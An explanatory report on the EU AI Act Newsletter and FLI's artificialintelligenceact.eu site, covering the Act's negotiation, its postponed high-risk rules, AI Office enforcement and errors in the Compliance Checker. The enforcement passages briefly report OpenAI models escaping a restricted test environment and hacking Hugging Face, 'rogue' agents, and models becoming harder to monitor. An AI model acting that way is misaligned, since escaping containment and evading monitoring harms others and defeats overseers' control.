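# The EU AI Act Newsletter and artificialintelligenceact.eu

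## What is the EU AI Act Newsletter, who makes it and who reads it?

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a free email newsletter about the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, publishes it on Substack about every two weeks. It appears under the byline of Risto Uuk, who leads FLI's policy and research work in Europe. Each issue summarises a handful of official announcements, press articles and position papers in short paragraphs, with links to the originals. Issue #115 came out on 24 November 2026. FLI also runs a website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has the text of the law and tools for navigating it.

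### The law and the bodies around it

The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024, though its duties apply in stages. On its *AI Act* page, the Commission presents it as the world's first legal framework on AI. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act's drafters started from the EU's existing product safety rules and graded AI by risk. The Act bans a few practices and sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties fall mostly on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and partly on the deployer, who uses it at work.

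The final text of an EU law is often negotiated in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission. The AI Act went through one in 2023. Its first big amendment, the Digital Omnibus, went through another in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Providers of these models have their own duties, and can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

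FLI was founded in 2014. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn among FLI's five founders, and describes its work as grantmaking, education and advocacy. FLI is mainly concerned with extreme risk from powerful technology. It lobbies the EU institutions on the AI Act, and hired its first two EU staff, including Uuk, in 2021.

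### Launch and editor

The website came before the newsletter and dates from 27 August 2021, four months after the Commission's proposal, according to *The AI Act*, a post on the site (Uuk, 2021). Uuk announced the site in a comment that is still on his forum profile, *Risto Uuk*. He hoped it would be "a good resource for the general public" as well as for people following the regulation more closely.

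The newsletter followed early in 2022, though the date of its first issue has to be inferred. Counting back eighteen fortnights from issue #19, which covers 29 November to 12 December 2022, would put the first issue at the beginning of April, but FLI's monthly mailings point to an earlier start. On 18 February 2022, Will Jones (2022), in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*, was already inviting readers to subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter". On 31 January, Brakel and Uuk, then FLI's whole EU team, had told possible job applicants that their output included a position paper, the website, feedback to the Commission on liability and a paper on manipulation. They did not list an AI Act newsletter, and they asked people to sign up only for FLI's general one. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) covers Uuk's work on the Act but does not mention the AI Act newsletter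 either.

The lack of a mention is weak evidence, but a team that was recruiting had good reason to mention a new publication, so February 2022 looks like the best guess. Eighteen more issues by 12 December would then mean one about every sixteen days, which is close to the later pace. FLI may instead have opened the subscription page in February, with Uuk sending the first issue some weeks later. The newsletter was certainly running by 3 May, because Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* that Uuk "continues" it and linked to the newest edition.

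Jones also recommended the newsletter to people who needed a replacement for AI: Decoded, POLITICO's newsletter on AI policy, which Melissa Heikkilä had just stopped writing. FLI promoted the newsletter alongside its own advocacy. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), sent on 14 April, ended its account of Tegmark's appearance before a European Parliament hearing with a link to sign up.

Before FLI hired him as a policy researcher, Uuk earned a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and did research on trustworthy AI for the Commission. By October 2026 he was FLI's head of European policy and research (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). He is also writing a doctorate at KU Leuven on the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor biography, *Risto Uuk*. He therefore follows the law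 closely for both his job and his thesis, which helps explain how one person can keep producing the newsletter. This work also makes him a participant in the debates he summarises.

### Inside an issue

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) has the subtitle "Global Rules After the Midterms". The issue then has a one-sentence introduction, an audio player and a line of welcome, followed by two sections, "Developments" and "Analyses".

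"Developments" has three items, all based on Commission news pages. One reports the second meeting of the Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society groups advise on the Act, and another reports the tenth meeting of the AI Board, where the member states sit. The third item is the best example of what a subscriber gets. It covers a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers of high-risk systems must complete before they start using them. In about 150 words, Uuk explains who has to do the assessment and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027. He adds that the template will be compulsory once it is final, that the Commission takes comments until 15 January 2027, and that deployers who want to try it out must volunteer by 4 December 2026. A compliance officer can note these dates without opening the Commission's page.

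The items under "Analyses" share a format and are nearly the same length. Each opens with a bold headline, names the writers and the outlet in its first sentence, and has its link on a single word, usually the verb ("report", "urge", "writes"). The first summarises a Financial Times article by Barbara Moens and Henry Foy on the EU's renewed push for a global AI agreement. The second covers an open letter in which three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for frontier models. The third covers a news story by Maximilian Henning of Rapporteur on the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

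Two of these are news reports and one is an appeal, so none is an analysis in the ordinary sense. The other heading, "Developments", is just as loose. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) opened that section with a POLITICO article. An item's first sentence is a better guide to the kind of source behind it than its heading.

Almost everything in #115 is summary. Uuk doesn't write in the first person or judge the open letter, whose demands he introduces with "they argue" and "they call for". His judgement shows in which items he picks and what he puts in the title, and it may also show, less visibly, in how he condenses his sources. In the item on the AI Board, he writes without quotation marks that a Commission summit "showed strong interest in AI across Europe", so a reader can't tell whether that is his assessment or the Commission's view of its own event. In the Financial Times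 item, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warns about a hack by "rogue OpenAI agents". "Rogue" could be her word, the newspaper's or Uuk's. Anyone who wants to quote such a phrase has to follow the link first to check whose it is.

When Uuk writes in his own voice, he usually covers practical matters about the newsletter. For example, in issue #100, of 20 April 2026, he invited readers to ask him anything in the Substack chat.

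The early issues looked plainer. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) has a date range, "29/11/22-12/12/22", where later issues have a topical title. Its first section, "Legislative Process", covers the Council's common position on the draft law and a draft request from the Commission for technical standards. The second, "Analyses", has six items, from the digital rights group Access Now, the European Digital SME Alliance, the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, Mozilla, the Center for Data Innovation and the company Holistic AI. The summaries vary in length more than they do now, from about 100 words to nearly 190, and they credit organisations, where #115 names individual reporters. The editing was also rougher, and one sentence on the Council's position has two clashing verbs that both say the compliance framework is simplified.

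The method hardly changed in the four years between the two issues. The newsletter kept the heading "Legislative Process" for more than two years after the law was adopted. The outline on radio.at's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* page shows it in issue #110, of 8 September 2026. "Developments" replaced it in #111, two weeks later. By then the Omnibus was in force and the AI Office had begun to use its powers, so most of the official news concerned enforcement.

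### Rhythm and audio

Uuk published 96 issues in the 206 weeks from 12 December 2022, the last day that #19 covers, to #115, or one every fifteen days on average. A strict fortnightly schedule would have produced 103, so "biweekly" is a fair description. The Substack archive of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* has twelve issues between 8 July and 15 December 2025, none of them more than nineteen days after the one before. The longest gap in the autumn of 2026 was three weeks, between #113 and #114. Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists *The EU AI Act Newsletter* as weekly, which these dates rule out, and as having "only free issues".

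Subscribers have also been able to listen to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* since 2024. The oldest narration listed in the podcast directory podm8 is of #52, dated 14 May 2024. The German platform radio.de lists 64 episodes up to #115, which is the number expected if every issue from #52 onward was narrated. The company TYPE III AUDIO makes the recordings, which last eight to ten minutes. Several outlines from the spring of 2026 include "Discussion about this post" and "Ready for more?", which are standard text on Substack pages. This suggests that software reads out the web page and nobody edits the script first.

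Timestamps in the outlines give a rough measure of how Uuk divides an issue. In the eight issues from #96 to #103, which are listed on the newsletter's Apple Podcasts page, the opening section took about two minutes and 25 seconds on average. In #111 to #115 it took about three minutes and 40 seconds. The section may have grown partly because its broader heading now also covers press reports, and partly because there was more official activity to report. Thirteen issues are too few to tell how much each contributed.

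FLI later added an interview series, *The EU AI Act Conversations*, and the Substack page is now called "The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast". The newsletter itself had already included some guests' views. Uuk announced that issue #97 (9 March 2026) featured Carina Prunkl, lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, discussing what that report means for implementing the Act.

### Subscribers and readers

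According to FLI's website, the newsletter has "over 40,000" subscribers. The figure is undated and probably old. The sign-up box on Taylor Jones's page *Estonian* (2024) had the same sentence in 2025 as the site has in 2026, and the box still offers news of the "proposed" AI Act, more than two years after the law entered into force. FLI has left outdated text on other pages too. On the web page of its February 2022 mailing, FLI invites visitors to join "over 20,000+" subscribers to its general newsletter in one box and "70,000+" in another.

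Uuk's Tech Policy Press biography lists "over 45,000" subscribers for the AI Act newsletter, again without a date. The most recent dated figure is more than 47,000, which Uuk gave in a September 2025 post. The three numbers are consistent with slow growth. All of them appear to come from FLI or Uuk, and they count addresses on a mailing list rather than readers. Visible engagement on Substack is small. Most issues in the second half of 2025 drew between 11 and 24 likes, with one exception, "Pause the AI Act?" of 8 July, which drew 163. People who read a newsletter in their inbox rarely click a like button, so likes are weak evidence of how many people read it.

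FLI calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers on the AI Act" on its site. The only evidence it gives is the total number of subscribers, which doesn't show how many of them are policymakers. It cites no survey or named official, and doesn't break subscribers down by profession.

Other outside sources do endorse the newsletter. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that shares FLI's concern with extreme risks, recommends it to readers of its own *AI Safety Newsletter*. The blurb for a podcast episode, The Creative Process' *AI & The Future of Life with RISTO UUK*, calls it "one of the most widely read newsletters on the EU AI Act". The blurb shares so many details with Uuk's Tech Policy Press biography, including the same two former collaborators, that both are probably based on text he supplied. On Jahangir's October 2026 podcast, Uuk explained the state of EU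 policy before an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. This is good evidence that journalists treat Uuk as an authority on the subject, but only indirect evidence about his newsletter.

During the years of negotiation, the Brussels journalist Luca Bertuzzi had a stronger claim than the newsletter to being the leading source on the Act. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist described him as "widely regarded as the leading source" on the talks. Universiteit Leiden's *Gianclaudio Malgieri on the AI Act on Luiza's Live Talks* (2024) lists Bertuzzi and Uuk on the same panel. It praises Bertuzzi for his "invaluable coverage" of the policymaking and Uuk for the AI Act Explorer, the searchable edition of the law on FLI's website.

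Uuk's method supports the same conclusion. He mostly summarises Commission announcements and journalists' reporting, so an official who deals with the Act every day will often have seen the originals already. People further from Brussels, such as compliance officers, researchers or the staff of small charities, probably gain more. Some of the articles he condenses sit behind expensive subscriptions (the POLITICO piece in #112 links to the outlet's professional service), and a free 150-word summary is useful to someone who couldn't otherwise read them. Many policymakers may still subscribe. FLI could settle the question by publishing how many of its 47,000 addresses belong to the EU institutions and national ministries.

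## What did the newsletter report as the law was negotiated, delayed and enforced?

My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* gives the date and opening text of all fifty issues from #52 to #101, so anyone can check much of what the newsletter has reported since May 2024 and when.

### The negotiation, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022 the Council adopted its position on the draft law, and Uuk led issue #19 of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter with it. Uuk reported that the governments wanted to narrow the definition of AI to machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, ban social scoring by private companies, and exempt national security, defence and military uses. The Council put off deciding how to regulate general-purpose systems, which turned out to be the hardest question. It wanted to deal with them through implementing acts, which are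 detailed rules that the Commission adopts once a law has passed.

Issue #19 doesn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, the second day the issue covers. The most closely related item is a summary of an event organised by Mozilla. One takeaway was that the draft followed a product safety model, which fits badly with AI that has no single purpose.

A year later, that problem nearly stopped the law from passing. On 9 November 2023, at a meeting of one of the Council's technical committees, governments led by France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, as most people then called general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* says Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, and attributes the governments' reversal to pressure from national AI companies.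 The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, a European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would get some leeway on sanctions, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Fortune (2023) reported that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was leading the lobbying for Mistral, an AI company he co-founded. It also quoted Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), as saying that Parliament could not accept the proposal.

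Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, after more than 37 hours of talks by Agence Europe's count. The final law puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models.

It isn't clear how Uuk covered those weeks, because searches by number and title turn up none of the issues from June to December 2023, and the podcast listings start too late to fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning against the three governments' proposal at the time in *Save the EU AI Act*, an issue of its general monthly newsletter, but that isn't evidence of what Uuk wrote.

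By May 2024, when the listings begin, Uuk was reporting the formal steps quickly. He covered the Council's final approval (21 May) a week later, in #53, and the law's entry into force (1 August) four days later, in #58.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice, so the first dispute was over who would write the code. In #56, on 8 July 2024, Uuk summarised a letter to the AI Office from seven MEPs, including Voss. They wanted civil society to help draft the code, and feared that the Commission would at first involve only the model providers and let them define their own practices. Uuk's source was POLITICO's Morning Tech newsletter, and he noted that the letter was "unfortunately behind a paywall".

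The process did open up, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, as Uuk reported in #61. According to #59, the Commission also extended a six-week summer consultation to 18 September after eleven tech associations complained about it.

After the first draft appeared, Uuk opened #67 (16 December 2024) with a critique by Yacine Jernite and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They thought the transparency measures were mostly well directed. They objected mainly to the draft's list of systemic risks, which they thought focused too much on remote hazards and too little on immediate ones. This criticism is in some tension with FLI's own concern with extreme risk.

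The newsletter also reported delays to the Code. In October 2024, #63 gave April 2025 as the date for the final version, based on a Euractiv report. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, of 13 May 2025, cited Euronews in reporting that the drafters had missed a 2 May deadline and that the Commission now aimed to publish before August. The same issue covered an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that nearly half the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, while civil society had less access. If they are right, the MEPs' worry of the previous summer was partly justified. The Commission maintained that everyone had had an equal chance to contribute.

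The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and Uuk reported it in #82, eleven days later. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and a third on safety and security for providers of the most advanced ones.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market had two more years to comply, as #83 explained, but OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, too late to qualify. On 15 September, in #86, Uuk reported doubts about whether GPT-5 complied, particularly on the disclosure of training data. The AI Office could not fine anyone for almost another year.

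OpenAI now states on its help pages that it publishes the training-content summaries that Article 53(1)(d) requires. Some summaries are still missing across the industry. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from August 2026, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL concedes that OpenAI might not owe a separate summary for Sol if that model is built on Luna.

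### The delay to the high-risk rules

Postponing the high-risk duties took more than a year from the first hints to the final law, so it is a good test of what a regular reader of the newsletter knew and when.

In #72, on 3 March 2025, Uuk cited a Euractiv report that the Commission would include the AI Act in a wider package on digital rules. The AI Office's director played this down, describing it as a look at how to simplify compliance for small firms. On 8 July, #81 opened with a Reuters report that companies including Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML had asked for a delay of years and the Commission had refused. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". The high-risk duties would start in August 2026 as planned.

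A subscriber who stopped reading at that point would have been left with the wrong impression. Still, the summary was accurate, and it mentioned the Commission's plan to propose simpler digital rules later in the year, which eventually led to the delay.

My Podcast Data's listing shows the order in which the newsletter gave further hints of a delay. On 19 August, six weeks after "no pause", #84 cited a POLITICO report that Germany wanted lighter rules and that the Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, had indicated that a decision on a pause was still to come. On 3 November, #89 summarised a story by Luca Bertuzzi, by then at the subscription news service MLex, about a draft paper from Germany's digital ministry that asked for a one-year extension. On 17 November, #90 said in its subtitle that the Commission was expected to propose delaying key parts of the law by a year.

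Two days later, the Commission went further than #90 had predicted and proposed a delay of up to 16 months, depending on when technical standards and other support for companies were ready. Work on the standards had been slow. In December 2022, #19 covered the Commission's draft request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Almost three years later, #89 reported that the two bodies were taking "exceptional measures" to speed up the work.

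Both Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The rules would apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027, 16 months after the original date, and to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts or toys, from 2 August 2028. Issue #98 reported both dates on 24 March 2026, four months before they became law. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that the full Parliament had backed the dates by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

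The table shows how long Uuk's readers waited for each of the main steps.

| Step | Date | Issue | Days later | Uuk's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the delay | 19 November 2025 | #91 | 12 | Commission |
| Parliament votes | 26 March 2026 | #99 | 12 | Parliament |
| Talks with the Council fail | 29 April 2026 | #101 | 5 | POLITICO, Euractiv |
| Provisional deal | 7 May 2026 | #102 | 13 | Commission |

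The failed talks mattered because the original duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 if the amendment had come too late. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported that negotiators gave up after 12 hours and planned to resume in May. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarised a POLITICO report that the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sector's laws instead of the AI Act. Several governments and the centre-left objected. The newsletter also summarised a Euractiv report that the German chancellor's coalition partners had written to their MEPs to oppose the idea.

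That issue, published on 4 May, reported that no date had been set for new talks. Three days later, Reuters (2026) reported a provisional deal. The next issue appeared on 20 May, so anyone who relied on the newsletter alone went almost two weeks without news of the deal. The gap came while companies were deciding whether to prepare for August.

The item on the deal in #102 was also less informative than the one on the breakdown. Uuk based it on the Commission's statement, and The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported that the EU had agreed to "simplify AI rules to boost innovation". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reposted the Reuters story, wrote in its headline that Parliament and the Council had agreed to "water down" the Act. Machinery had been the main sticking point in #101, but Uuk wrote only that the deal "clarified" how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit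 together, so readers couldn't tell which side had prevailed. Reuters reported that the deal excluded machinery.

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). More changes may follow, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the package it belongs to as the first step in a wider simplification of EU digital law.

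The Omnibus also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which the newsletter followed from the start. In January 2026, #94 cited a POLITICO report that 57 MEPs wanted to outlaw these apps after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Parliament included a ban in its position in March, the May deal kept it, and it took effect on 2 December, as EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported.

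### The AI Office and enforcement

Issue #77, in May 2025, contained the first detailed sign of how the AI Office would police advanced models. The Office planned to spend €9.08 million on six contracts for outside technical help. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth was for software to test models. The issue also relayed a warning in Bloomberg Law from Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry.

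On 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* described the AI Office's enforcement powers, drawing mainly on a Lawfare article by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School. From 2 August, the AI Office could demand documents from providers (Article 91), have their models independently evaluated (Article 92), and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover, both for breaching the providers' duties themselves and for failing to comply with requests for information or evaluation. The newsletter's summary mentions only fines for failing to comply with such requests, so it understates the risk to providers.

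Citing the AI Office's Q&A, Uuk also reported that the office would keep starting with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these proved insufficient. Lawyers appear to read the document the same way (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The informal stage was short for some companies. Wright (2026) notes in *AI Round-Up* that the formal requests of 24 August went to leading AI labs and asked for details of their security practices.

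By autumn the coverage was mostly about whether enforcement was strong enough. In #112, on 6 October, Uuk summarised a POLITICO report in which Voss, who had fought for binding rules in 2023, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The same issue included a New York Times article that described more specific problems. The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. It was also unclear whether the rules applied to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

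In late November, Uuk reported in #115 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Asking such questions is the mildest of the powers described in #103. The open letter in the same issue urged the EU to be ready to use the rest, up to fines and removal from the market.

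### What the newsletter adds to the press, and what it can't check

Of the fifty issues in My Podcast Data's listing, 34 open with an official announcement or document, 14 with a journalist's report and two with an outside analysis. Most of the 14 journalists' reports are about conflict or delay, such as the MEPs' letter, Germany's requests, a missed deadline for guidelines and the failed talks. Official announcements mostly cover what the institutions have done or decided. Uuk's readers depend on a handful of reporters at POLITICO, Euractiv and MLex to learn who wanted what and who was losing.

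The newsletter's main contribution was to put events in order. Coverage of the steps from "no pause" to a 16-month delay was spread across Reuters, POLITICO, MLex and the Commission's website, and few people outside Brussels read all four. The newsletter collected the steps in one free, dated archive, along with letters and position papers that the press often ignores.

But Uuk can repeat his sources' mistakes. In #77 he repeated a Euronews report that Spain had named 22 bodies to protect fundamental rights under the Act. A Spanish reader commented that the government's list had 12, and linked to it, but the figure in the issue is still 22. In #70, a summary of a Le Monde article gave the start date of the duties for general-purpose models as 1 August 2025 instead of 2 August. That mistake could have been Le Monde's or Uuk's.

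The Spanish reader could make the correction because the government's list was public. Most subscribers can't check a summary of an MLex story about an unpublished German paper, or of a letter behind POLITICO's paywall. Mistakes are therefore most likely to go unnoticed in the summaries that are most useful to them.

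## What does artificialintelligenceact.eu offer, and how accurate is it?

Most of the Future of Life Institute's website restates a public law, so its errors are easier to find than the newsletter's. Its errors may also reach more people. The institute says more than 150,000 people use the site every month, but it doesn't date the figure or explain how it counts users. Even half that number would exceed the newsletter's subscriber count, which the institute put at over 50,000 on a page it updated in June 2026.

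### The text, the summaries and the guides

The main part of the site is the AI Act Explorer, where each article and recital has its own page. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain their purpose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in *The AI Act Explorer* that the project Digital Policy Alert supplied AI-generated summaries of the articles.

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a beta version of a new Explorer. Users can read the law in all 24 official EU languages, compare two languages side by side and share a link to a single paragraph. The new version also includes the Code of Practice, which the Commission published only in English. The Code's other language versions are AI translations, and FLI's *Code of Practice Explorer* asks readers to report problems and to treat the AI Office's PDFs as authoritative. In August FLI was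 still promising a chatbot.

FLI offers a ten-minute "high-level summary" for people who don't want to read the law itself. A copy on a Portuguese site, STEP's *High-level summary of the AI Act* (2024), is dated 27 February 2024 and has a note that FLI revised the text that May. The site also has guides for specific groups, including small businesses, whistleblowers and makers of AI therapy tools. The Future of Life Institute's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026) is for recruitment firms.

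Outside experts wrote some of this material. Mohrs and Zenner (2024) state on their infographic about the member states' tasks that they take "no responsibility" for its correctness. FLI has marked at least one old guide as outdated. That guide, about which companies count as providers of GPAI models, now opens with "This content is outdated" and a link to the replacement. Several pages more important than that guide needed the same warning in August 2026 but didn't have it.

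### How the Compliance Checker works

Many companies can't easily tell which of the law's duties apply to them. FLI cites a study by appliedAI of 106 business AI systems, in which 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear. The Compliance Checker is a free questionnaire meant to help, mainly for small firms and startups. FLI also publishes its logic as a PDF flowchart, the Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?*, last updated on 28 July 2025. It works like this:

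1. The user reads the legal definition of an AI system and decides whether the product fits. Roughly, it is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.
2. The user picks one of six roles, including provider, deployer and importer. A firm with two roles has to go through the questions twice. Providers and deployers pick up their first duty here, "AI literacy", which concerns their staff's understanding of AI.
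3. The next question is about changes to the system. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider in law and takes on a provider's heavier duties. FLI calls this a "status change".
4. Then come the high-risk categories. The first are regulated products, such as cars, lifts and medical devices, followed by the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, such as education, policing and employment. A system in one of those areas can escape the label if it only does something minor, like a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.
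5. The user states the connection to the EU, for example that the firm has its offices there or that people there use the system's output.
6. The last questions cover exclusions (such as military use), banned practices, transparency duties and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

### A company that buys a CV-screening tool

Suppose a private company in the EU buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs and uses it unchanged under the vendor's name. The company is a deployer. It selects no modifications or product categories, then ticks "Employment" in the Annex III list.

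The next question is the easiest to get wrong. The company should answer that the risk is significant, because FLI notes in a hint that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring applicants on their skills and work history is almost certainly profiling. The company may miss this if it thinks its tool is exempt as a "preparatory task" because a recruiter makes the final decision.

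The remaining questions are simple. The company has its offices in the EU, and none of the exclusions, bans or transparency duties apply. It doesn't need a fundamental rights impact assessment because it isn't a public body and doesn't provide public services. Its system is high-risk, and it has two duties: AI literacy and the deployer's obligations in Article 26. The Article 26 obligations include following the vendor's instructions, having a competent person oversee the tool, keeping its logs and telling applicants about it.

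This classification is correct, but the PDF is unclear about the company's status. Some of its high-risk branches read "All others: High-risk, Become a Provider". Taken literally, that would make every deployer of a high-risk system a provider. Under Article 25, only deployers who rebrand or change such a system become providers. A later question applies only to deployers of high-risk systems, so FLI presumably means the narrower rule.

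Another branch looks like a mistake. Users who ticked a product in question HR2, which includes medical devices and toys, get a "High-risk Exception" and the advice that only Article 112 applies to them. In the Act, that exception is for the products in question HR1, such as cars and aircraft. FLI probably reordered the questions and missed a cross-reference. A maker of AI medical devices that followed the PDF would wrongly conclude that it had almost no duties. The web form may not have this fault.

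The PDF also leaves out some companies that need an impact assessment. Its last question covers public bodies and private providers of public services, but Article 27 also applies to deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

FLI last revised the flowchart a year before the Digital Omnibus took effect, so none of this reflects that law. The CV company would learn its duties from the flowchart, but not when they start. FLI's timeline gives the date as 2 August 2026, whereas the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027. FLI also tells companies to "ensure a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but under the Omnibus they only have to promote adequate knowledge, according to the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The flowchart's list of banned practices lacks the new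 bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, though these don't affect a company that screens CVs.

### What FLI has had to fix

FLI publishes a changelog for the checker, which shows how hard it is to turn this law into a form. On 26 March 2024, FLI fixed a bug that had stopped the checker from showing deployers their main duties. Before the fix, the CV company's result would have left out the most important part.

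On 1 April 2025 FLI moved the high-risk questions much earlier in the form. A firm's role and a system's risk depend on each other. For example, a firm that rebrands a system becomes its provider only if the system is high-risk, so the form can't determine the firm's role until the risk is established. The drawback of the new order is that a firm with no connection to the EU now answers several questions before learning that the law doesn't apply.

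FLI also added the AI literacy duty to the checker on 15 April, ten weeks after the duty began to apply. The next day it stopped treating authorised representatives, who act in the EU on behalf of a provider, as providers. On 3 July it stopped showing importers and distributors duties that they have only if the system is high-risk. Before these corrections, the checker had listed too many duties for some users and too few for others.

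To its credit, FLI publishes these mistakes. It also had an outside researcher, Tomas Bueno Momcilovic of the institute Fortiss, stress-test the logic. But the changelog has no entries between March 2024 and April 2025, when the law got its final text and the first bans took effect.

The Explorer also had early problems. In February 2024, FLI added eleven articles missing from its edition of the draft, including Article 3, which contains the definitions.

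### What was still wrong in August 2026

On 26 August 2026, the questions and answers below the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* still listed the fines from the European Parliament's 2023 position. The highest fine in the final law is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* correctly states. The institute says its numbers come from Parliament's "adopted position", but a newcomer wouldn't know that the final law differs.

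The Future of Life Institute's *Implementation Timeline* was also out of date. On 23 August it was still labelled "Last updated: 1 August 2024", although FLI promises on the page to add any new dates that EU bodies announce.

| Point | FLI's page, August 2026 | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Fine for breaching a deployer's duties | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
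| Support for small firms | Article 55 | Article 62 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Article 69 | Article 95 |
| High-risk duties for hiring tools begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Each country must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The error in the highest fine is the best known but probably not the most harmful, because few companies run banned systems. The second row matters more to ordinary users, and FLI's figure there is too low. For small firms it is too high, by a much larger margin. FLI says the higher of the two amounts always applies, but Article 99 sets the lower one as the limit for small and medium-sized companies. If the CV company had 50 staff and a turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine would be €10 million according to FLI but €300,000 under the Act.

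FLI also makes smaller errors. It includes "toys using voice assistance" among the systems that the Act bans, but the Act doesn't ban talking toys as such, and the checker's own list of possible high-risk products includes toys. In the timeline, FLI dates a Commission report to 1 December 2028, which is eight months before 1 August 2029, but the report is due nine months before.

FLI's newer pages are more reliable. The Explorer has the final article numbers, so a user who looks up Article 55 there finds the rules for the most powerful GPAI models and can tell that something is wrong. FLI also has a separate page on the Omnibus. The problem seems to be maintenance, since FLI keeps publishing new guides but rarely updates the old ones. It directs feedback on the checker, the Explorer and the timeline to one person, its design and web manager Taylor Jones.

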